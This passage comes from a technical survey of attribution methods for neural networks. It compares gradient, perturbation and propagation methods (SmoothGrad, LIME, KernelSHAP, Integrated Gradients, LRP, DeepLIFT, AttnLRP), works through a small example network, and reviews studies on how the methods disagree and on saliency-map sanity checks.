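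Both methods depend on structure that a given model may lack. SPEX can fail if many groups matter, and ProxySPEX does worse if large interactions appear without smaller ones. The evidence so far favours the assumption that few groups matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared language models' outputs on every possible mask with those of a surrogate that contained only the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions, and found very small errors. However, checking every mask is possible only for inputs with few features, so this result does not show whether the assumption holds for long documents. Both teams also concede that a list of interactions is harder to read than a list of weights, which matters because a surrogate is meant to be a simple explanation.

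### Regression on the parts of a prompt

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) treats the question of which parts of a prompt help as a surrogate problem. The researchers asked two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to complete "3+2=". They preceded the question with one of seven instructions or none, and with any subset of a fixed set of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. They ran all 8 × 2^10 = 8,192 possible prompts, so the result has no sampling error. The score was the probability of "5" as the next token, divided by its probability when the model saw the question alone.

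A linear surrogate with one weight for each of the 17 components explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B's scores and 76% in GPT-OSS-20B's. Its weights correlated with Shapley values at 0.97 and 0.997, respectively. Every wrong example lowered the score in both models. The effects of the instructions were less predictable. "Pretend you're a math expert" slightly helped Mistral-7B, with a weight of 0.05, but was the most harmful component in GPT-OSS-20B, with a weight of −3.06.

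Adding interactions between the worked examples raised the explained share to about 85% for Mistral-7B and 80% for GPT-OSS-20B. Most interactions between two wrong examples were positive, so a second wrong example usually added less harm than it would have done alone.

The surrogate's constant is its prediction for the question alone. That prompt has a score of 1 by definition, but the constant is 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. The surrogate fits the 8,192 prompts reasonably well as a group but is far off for the one from which a user would probably start. Its weights describe the average effect of adding a component to a prompt that already contains about half the examples. To learn what an instruction does to the bare question, one would have to give short prompts more weight in the regression, or run the question with and without the instruction and compare the results.

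## Do the three families approximate the same thing?

A surrogate's weights depend on which altered inputs it has to match. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that the same holds for gradient methods, which also amount to fitting a linear model to the network, even though nobody runs a regression. They call this local function approximation. An explanation of the network f at the input x₀ is the simple model g that makes this average as small as possible:

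E_ξ [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is random noise that turns x₀ into an altered input, so its distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f at the altered input. The loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when g and f agree throughout the neighbourhood.

LIME and KernelSHAP use the squared difference between outputs. For the gradient methods, Han and colleagues use a gradient-matching loss, which compares slopes:

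ℓ = ‖∇_ξ f − ∇_ξ g‖²

Functions with the same slopes everywhere can differ only by a constant, so this loss determines the weights of a linear model but not its constant term. The two losses cover eight methods:

| Method | How the noise alters the input | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | The same, as σ shrinks to zero | Slopes |
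| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies all features by one random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The same, with numbers ever closer to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Removes random features, favouring masks close to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Removes random features, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
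| Occlusion | Removes one feature at a time | Drops in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. The baseline is zero wherever the table mentions multiplying or removing.

Small changes to the noise can change the attributions. Multiplying both features of the example network by the same random number keeps the altered inputs on the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), which gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients, (2/3, 1/3). If each feature had its own random number, the altered inputs would fill the whole rectangle between those two points. The slope is 1 in only a quarter of that rectangle, so the attributions would be (1/2, 1/4) and would no longer sum to 1.

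### SmoothGrad as a regression

To see how an average of gradients can be a best fit, take altered inputs x₀ + ξ, where the entries of ξ are independent Gaussian noise, and a linear model g = b + wᵀξ. The slope of g is w everywhere, so the average gradient-matching loss is

E ‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖²

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = E[∇f(x₀ + ξ)]. This average gradient over the noisy copies is SmoothGrad.

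Comparing outputs gives the same weights. The quantity to minimise is then E[(f(x₀ + ξ) − b − wᵀξ)²], and its derivative with respect to w is zero when

E[ξ f(x₀ + ξ)] = b E[ξ] + E[ξξᵀ] w = σ² w

because the noise has mean zero and each entry has variance σ². The left side contains only outputs. A property of the Gaussian density p turns them into slopes: its derivative is ∂p/∂ξ_i = −ξ_i p/σ². Integration by parts then gives

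E[ξ_i f(x₀ + ξ)] = σ² E[∂f/∂x_i (x₀ + ξ)]

which is known as Stein's lemma. Dividing by σ² gives w = E[∇f(x₀ + ξ)] again. As σ shrinks, the noisy copies close in on x₀, and the average slope approaches the plain gradient, provided the slope doesn't jump at x₀ itself.

A regression on enough noisy copies of (2, 1) with σ = 1 would therefore give the same values as SmoothGrad, (0.079, 0.079), using only queries to the network.

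Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) had already proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation when C-LIME draws its samples from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad, weights them equally, keeps every feature and doesn't sort values into bins. Ordinary LIME breaks several of these conditions.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME also differ in how many samples they need. Agarwal and colleagues derive guarantees in which the number of samples grows with ln(d) for SmoothGrad and with d·ln(d) for C-LIME, where d is the number of features. This makes sense because each gradient supplies d slopes, while each query supplies one output. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad converged with fewer than C-LIME. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the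 explanations of two inputs differ by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where M is the size of the largest gradient. Increasing the noise σ makes the explanation more stable, but it then describes a wider neighbourhood.

### Where propagation rules coincide with gradients

No propagation method appears among the eight, but some coincide with methods that do. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrite LRP and DeepLIFT as an ordinary backward pass that changes only the factor at each activation function. Let a be the activation function, z its input, and z′ its input when the network runs on the baseline:

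| Method | Factor at the activation function |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | a′(z) |
| LRP, basic rule | a(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (a(z) − a(z′)) / (z − z′) |

For a ReLU, the first two factors are equal, which gives the equivalence derived earlier. It also holds for networks with biases, as long as the relevance assigned to each bias stays there. Sarpong and Commey state it only for networks without biases, but the proof doesn't require that restriction. The equivalence fails if the biases' relevance is redistributed to the inputs, or if the activation function is a sigmoid. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so a(z)/z becomes very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated relevance on a few features.

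LRP and DeepLIFT coincide when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and the activation function passes through the origin. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can differ once a network has more than one hidden unit, but their results were usually close in experiments, especially for simple models.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give different attributions when a network multiplies signals, as the gates in many language models do. Ancona and colleagues give the example h = ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2), which rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (2, 1). Integrated Gradients attributes 0.75 of this increase to x1 and 0.25 to x2. DeepLIFT, using the ordinary derivative for the product, attributes 1 to each input, for a total of 2, twice the actual increase.

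### What falls outside the framework

Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT and LRP because their results can depend on how a network computes its function. The example network can be rebuilt to show this. For inputs that aren't negative, capping x1 at 1 beforehand makes no difference to the output:

m = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1)

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − m − x2)

Integrated Gradients still gives (2/3, 1/3) at (2, 1), but DeepLIFT now gives (1/2, 1/2). From the baseline to this input, x1 rises by 2 and m by only 1, so the multiplier from x1 to m is 1/2. The sum m + x2 rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier from the sum to the output is also 1/2. The contribution of x1 is therefore 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, and that of x2 is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. A method that approximates the function would have to give the same answer for both networks.

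Guided back-propagation fails more clearly. It gives (0, 0) at (0.3, 0.2), where the example network is rising, and that is not the best fit in any neighbourhood of the point. Grad-CAM assigns its values to the cells of an internal layer and discards the negative ones, so it doesn't produce a linear model of the input. Maps that show only the size of each gradient also fail, since they cannot reproduce a negative weight.

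*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) gives a different common form that covers more methods, including DeepLIFT and several LRP rules. It describes each method as a way of dividing the terms of a Taylor expansion among the inputs. But many ways of dividing a score fit this description, so it gives less reason to expect the results to agree.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

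If an explanation is a fit to one neighbourhood, it may fit badly in another. Han and colleagues make this precise. Let G be the class of simple models, and let d be the worst error of the best model in G over all possible inputs:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over x of ℓ(f, g, x))

They prove that any explanation g*, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood.

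For the proof, we choose the new neighbourhood to be the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* has its largest error in the whole domain. The largest error on this line is then the largest error g* makes anywhere, which can't be smaller than d, the largest error of the best simple model.

In the example, every linear explanation is off by at least 1/3 for some input between (0, 0) and (2, 1). The linear function with the smallest worst-case error over these inputs is 1/3 + (x1 + x2)/3, which is off by at most 1/3. The plain gradient at (2, 1) corresponds to the constant function 1, which is exact around (2, 1) but off by 1 at (0, 0).

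The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The new neighbourhood can stretch to any point in the domain, so the theorem does not count against an explanation used only for inputs close to x₀. It concerns the largest error, which may occur at a single unusual input while the average error stays small. When the network itself belongs to the simple class, d is zero and the theorem is trivially true. The theorem also does not imply that any two particular methods must disagree.

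### One network, many answers

The table shows the results for the example network with the baseline (0, 0). It includes (0.3, 0.2), where the output is still rising, for comparison with (2, 1), where the output has levelled off.

| Method | At (0.3, 0.2) | At (2, 1) | Reason for the result at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | The output is flat in the immediate surroundings |
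| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 1 | (0.64, 0.64) | (0.079, 0.079) | 7.9% of noisy copies land where the output rises |
| Gradient times input | (0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0) | The slopes are zero |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.3, 0.2) | (2/3, 1/3) | The output rises along a third of the line from the baseline |
| LRP, basic rule | (0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0) | The output bias absorbs the whole score |
| LRP, bias shares divided equally | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.75, 0.25) | The rule hands the biases' shares to the inputs |
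| DeepLIFT | (0.3, 0.2) | (2/3, 1/3) | The hidden unit's average slope from the baseline is 1/3 |
| Guided back-propagation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | The rule discards the negative signal |
| Occlusion | (0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0) | Either input alone keeps the output at 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | All four masks count equally |
| LIME, weights falling with distance | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | The empty mask counts for little |
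| KernelSHAP | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | The fit must be exact for the empty and the full mask |

At (0.3, 0.2) most methods agree, because the network is linear between the baseline and that point. One of the exceptions is LRP with the biases' shares divided equally, which ranks x2 above x1 even though x1 contributes more. *GRANITE* (2026) presents a method that searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree, as most do here.

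At (2, 1) five rows contain (0, 0), but for different reasons. Occlusion returns zeros because either input alone gives the same output as both, while the basic LRP rule returns zeros because a bias absorbs the relevance. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

The (0.3, 0.2) column also shows a division that Han and colleagues derive for linear models. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five methods in their framework return each weight multiplied by its input. For continuous data, they recommend the methods that return the weights, because they believe an explanation should reproduce the model whenever it can.

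That is good advice for someone who wants to know how the output would change, but less good for someone who wants to know what produced it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of capital after ten years, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. Judged by the weights, x2 is the better investment, but with 100 dollars in x1 and 1 dollar in x2, x1 accounts for 105 of the 115 dollars.

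The choice of test can also favour one group of methods. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should leave the prediction almost unchanged. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the masking methods did best when the researchers set those features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise instead.

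### How often methods disagree

Practitioners encountered these differences before there was a theory of them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

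Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both. Rank agreement is very strict. If two lists contain the same eleven words in the same order, except that the top word in one is at the bottom of the other, every word has a different rank, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

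One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images, with enough samples that random variation had little effect. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the first two methods, which measure weights, did not agree with the other two, which measure contributions.

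On news sentences, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. The pattern was also different, as all four gradient methods correlated more with one another than with the masking methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had 0.001. These two figures aren't comparable, since LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large image segments and the gradient methods ranked single pixels.

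In a separate study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another 32% were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness or something similar.

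More recent studies find the same mixture of agreement and conflict:

- In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated at 0.96 or more, while the correlation of the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients was as low as −0.35.
- In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), the pairwise rank correlations among SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 over 116 internal features. The two gradient-based methods agreed strongly with each other and only moderately with SHAP.
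- For credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten top features over the whole dataset, but LIME's top feature was only eleventh for SHAP.
- In a pilot study of blood smears, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) describes a detection for which Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact, LIME the parasite and SHAP nothing in particular.

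Some reported agreement between methods is no better than chance. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used LIME and Integrated Gradients to rank a language model's written explanations by how well they matched the evidence behind its answers. The two methods chose the same top explanation about 20% of the time and shared about 60% of their top three. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but with five explanations per question, two unrelated rankings would agree about as often.

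Disagreement also arises within a single family. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) altered radar images one patch at a time to explain a network that detects floods in them. Changing only the size and shape of the patches, or the values that replaced them, produced contradictory maps.

### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey conclude that studies should state their choices, and propose a checklist of ten items:

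- About the question: the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
- About the method: how it represents missing features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and the number of samples with their random seeds and uncertainty.
- About the evidence: whether the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

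Before reporting that two methods disagree, a researcher should check that both explain the same output using the same features, compare their baselines and how they treat missing features, and estimate the sampling error. These checks would have revealed the mismatch between pixels and segments in the photograph results, but they don't determine which baseline or neighbourhood to choose.

Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model. This is too strong, because the disagreement also depends on the model. If a network is linear and the baseline is zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP all give the same answer. When they differ by more than sampling error, the network must be non-linear somewhere between the baseline and the input. In the example, gradient times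 input differs from Integrated Gradients because the output has levelled off, and occlusion gives (0, 0) where KernelSHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) because either input alone produces the same output as both together.

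## Do backward rules describe the function the network learned?

Propagation rules depend on the network's structure, so one rule can give different explanations of the same function, as DeepLIFT did when the example network capped x1 first. Whether that is a defect depends on what an explanation should describe. A separate problem with some rules is that their heatmaps hardly change when the network's last layers compute something different.

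### Should equivalent networks get equal explanations?

Sundararajan and colleagues think backward rules should describe the function the network learned. They define attribution as assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, without referring to hidden units. They also argue that an explanation shouldn't depend on the random starting point of training, which can determine which of two sets of weights a network ends up with, even when both compute the same function.

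Gradients satisfy this requirement because of the chain rule, which gives the same derivative whatever intermediate steps a network uses. DeepLIFT and LRP replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences, and Sundararajan and colleagues blame the violation on the chain rule failing for such ratios. Their formula has a single intermediate value, and in that case the ratios actually cancel correctly. The trouble starts when several signals meet in one unit, as they do in the two networks of their counterexample:

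f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The inner parts of f and g differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0. At (3, 1), both output 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for f but (2, −1) for g.

The example network also has an equivalent form. With s = x1 + x2 and inputs that aren't negative,

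1 − ReLU(1 − s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

The left side starts from 1 and subtracts any shortfall. The right side takes the sum and subtracts whatever exceeds 1. At (2, 1) its hidden units are 3 and 2, so the output is again 1. The LRP rule that follows only positive contributions (α = 1, β = 0) assigns the right side's whole score to the first hidden unit, which received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so the inputs get (2/3, 1/3). On the left side, the output bias is the only positive contribution, so the inputs get nothing.

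| Method, at (2, 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, or LRP with the basic rule | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| DeepLIFT | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Guided back-propagation | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LRP, positive contributions only | (0, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) |

The basic LRP rule avoids this problem because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT's results happen to match on this pair, but not on the others.

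*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives a more extreme case. It starts with a network in which parts of the image cannot affect the output, then inserts a linear layer before the classifier. Two neurons in this layer receive signals from those parts, but the signals cancel in the next layer, so the network's function stays the same. The positive-only rule propagates relevance through one signal but not the one that cancels it, so it assigns nearly all the relevance to regions that have no influence on the output.

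Defenders of propagation answer that an explanation should describe the network's actual computation. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes these methods as taking a "message-passing point of view", so the network's structure affects them by design. This answer has some merit, since the two forms of the example network do work differently, and someone who wants to edit or repair a network may need to know which form it has. But an explanation of the computation should then cover all of it, and the positive-only rule does not. In the right-hand form, it gives nothing to the second hidden unit, although without that unit the output would be 3.

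The defenders also don't think every difference in structure needs explaining. Many image networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which is a linear step once training is finished. Merging the two steps leaves the function unchanged but can alter the relevance, so researchers often merge them before applying the rules, which is called canonization. In doing so, they accept part of the case for invariance, because they treat the split into two steps as incidental. Researchers still disagree about which differences between computations matter, and the propagation rules don't settle that question.

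### Products inside attention

Canonization deals with batch normalisation, but transformers raise the problem again because attention multiplies signals. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half of its relevance. You and colleagues apply this to the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

- Grouped as (2 × 3) × 4, the factor 4 gets 12, and the other half is split again, which gives (6, 6, 12).
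- Grouped as 2 × (3 × 4), the factor 2 gets 12, which gives (12, 6, 6).

Setting any one factor to zero removes the entire 24, so leave-one-out (removing one feature at a time) gives all the factors equal credit. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 8 to each factor, regardless of how they are grouped.

To test whether this matters in a trained network, You et al. built two attention networks without a softmax, so that attention is just a product of the query, key and value matrices. One network computes (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV). With shared weights they are the same function, and they classified small images of handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, compared with 1 for Integrated Gradients. An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped this way. The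 experiment therefore demonstrates a flaw in the rule but doesn't measure how much the flaw distorts explanations of real models.

Invariant methods didn't always match leave-one-out scores well either. In the digit networks, the correlation with those scores was −0.37 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP.

You and colleagues then further trained BERT, a 12-layer language model, to classify the sentiment of short sentences (the SST dataset) and longer film reviews (IMDB). They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which holds attention weights constant. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking each token and measuring the change in the model's score. They also ran removal tests, in which the model's output should stay high when the least relevant tokens are removed first and drop quickly when the most relevant are removed first. The removal score below is the difference between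 the two results, so higher is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP on short sentences, but the two did about equally well on long reviews. Holding AttnLRP's attention weights constant in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suspect that the softmax rule is the problem. When several match scores are large but similar, attention looks evenly spread and we learn little from the local derivative, even though removing one of those tokens could change the output a lot.

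Supporters of propagation rules can cite the removal tests, in which Achtibat and colleagues reported better results for AttnLRP than for CP-LRP. In BERT, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on SST but worse on IMDB. *Playing the Network Backward* also found that AttnLRP did best of the compared methods on a vision transformer when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. Over the first 20% of removal steps, AttnLRP scored 6.43, against 7.50 for KernelSHAP and 8.08 for the plain gradient (lower is better).

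A poor match with leave-one-out is weak evidence against AttnLRP, because leave-one-out gives (0, 0) for the example network at (2, 1) and, on IMDB, had a removal score less than half that of either LRP method. But good removal scores don't resolve the objection about grouping, because a rule can rank tokens usefully and still depend on an arbitrary order of multiplication. In these experiments, implementation invariance was neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the effect of removing tokens.

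### Do heatmaps change when the weights do?

A weaker, undisputed requirement is that an explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this requirement into two tests, which later papers usually call sanity checks.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and recomputes the heatmap after each step. It also randomises single layers while leaving the others intact. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that produces the same heatmap for it as for a network trained on the true labels cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

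The first test covered an ImageNet classifier and smaller networks for digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided back-propagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from guided back-propagation resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in an image without any trained network. Such heatmaps can mislead people, because an object's outlines look like a plausible explanation.

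The maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when ignoring the signs of the attributions, but fell to about zero almost immediately when keeping them. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are. For these methods, a display that shows only the size of each attribution hides the part that depends on the weights.

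Some of the reported failure came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug had kept guided back-propagation's maps identical when early layers changed. In their own runs, the maps still stayed the same when the last layer changed.

### Why some rules ignore the last layers

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain guided back-propagation's behaviour by analysing a network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer, which applies many small filters to each patch of the image. A filter w responds to a patch y if w·y is positive. For filters with independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation c, the average over all filters, counting those that don't respond as zero, is

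E[w × 1(w·y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) × y / ‖y‖

In a network that has learned nothing, the average of the filters that respond to an image patch points in the direction of the patch. Guided back-propagation sets negative signals from the output to zero, so it adds up these filters with positive weights only, and the sum reproduces the patch. Doing this for every patch recovers the image, whichever class is being explained. In the plain gradient, positive and negative signals are equally likely, so the filters cancel and leave noise, which is the right result for such a network. Deconvolution also produces noise here, but it recovers the image once the network has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area.

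Trained filters respond to fewer patches, such as those with edges, so the method recovers only part of the image. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. When they slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed greatly but the guided map hardly changed. The guided map also stayed almost the same when they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised only the dense layers after them.

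This argument doesn't cover LRP, but Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several LRP settings and in deep Taylor decomposition. The cause is that relevance never becomes negative, a property Montavon and colleagues had designed into the deep Taylor rules. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B. Neuron A passes 70% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while neuron B passes 40% to A and 60% to B.

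| Layers passed | All relevance starts at A | All relevance starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers it barely matters where the relevance started. Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If Z_l is the matrix of shares for layer l, with no negative entries, then under mild conditions the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

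Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n ≈ c γᵀ

Multiplying this by any vector v gives c × (γᵀv), which is the fixed pattern c times a single number. The last layers determine v, so they can change only the heatmap's overall scale, and displays usually rescale heatmaps anyway.

They checked the theorem by sending random relevance backwards through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. For the positive-only rule, even the six-layer network was deep enough to make the patterns practically identical. On one photograph, this rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were also almost the same. When they compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, the similarity was close to 1 for the affected methods, where 1 means identical, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

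Allowing some negative relevance doesn't always prevent convergence. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 still converged. Much larger values avoided convergence in VGG-16 but made the maps noisy. Another common remedy uses the basic rule for the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional ones. With this remedy, the dense layers in VGG-16 could brighten or darken whole regions but couldn't change the details within them, and the convergence remained in ResNet-50.

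LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT were the only modified backward methods in the study to pass. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel variant lets positive and negative contributions influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

They offer two reasons why people hadn't noticed. First, without a correct explanation to compare against, it is easy to blame the network for an odd heatmap. Second, most test images contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. This may not matter much for some uses. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, low-level features can be enough to predict the disease.

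*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as showing the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than as giving each input a score. This reading fits the partial image recovery that Nie and colleagues describe, but it gives up the claim that the numbers are attributions.

### Objections to the randomisation test

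Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task distorts the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for an untrained network may too, so their similarity reveals little about the method.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ between trained and untrained networks. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. In their examples, both the plain gradient and guided back-propagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both photographs in an untrained one. On this evidence, guided back-propagation passes the test of comparing maps from trained and untrained networks, and they conclude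 that this test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Their results are compatible with the theory. They compared a trained network with a completely untrained one, so the convolutional layers differed too, and Nie and colleagues agree that those layers shape the guided map. They didn't test whether changing only the last layers would change the map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* to ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. Guided back-propagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on that test, but clearly better on a second one, which replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. The paper gives three reasons for this conflict.

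The first is that noise scores well. The usual measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so they look very different and pass easily. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

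Randomising a layer may also change the network's output very little. ResNets contain skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original scores. When the output is nearly unchanged, a faithful explanation should be too.

Finally, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. An image feature that doesn't affect their output stays irrelevant however the layers above are randomized, and strongly activated regions tend to dominate even under random weights. If one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of a second group with the same number of neurons, then by their theorem the chance that the second group outweighs a positive contribution from the first is at most about 3%.

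Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a pass-or-fail check on whether randomisation has any effect. They suggest comparing maps only on features to which the lower layers respond, and leaving out the part of an explanation that passes through skip connections. Both refinements depend on the architecture, so the test would lose its generality. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points out that the outcome also depends on how one randomises the weights.

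These objections are convincing against rankings of methods, but they don't undermine the evidence against the positive-only rules, because the comparison between the cat map and the dog map involves no random weights. The rules' good results on blurred photographs are probably consistent with their failure in that comparison. If a photograph shows one main object, a map of whatever the convolutional layers respond to will highlight it, and blurring the object will lower the score.

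### Comparing paths instead of heatmaps

A heatmap adds up everything that reaches each pixel, so two very different calculations can produce the same heatmap. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore compares the calculations themselves, which it represents as a game between two players.

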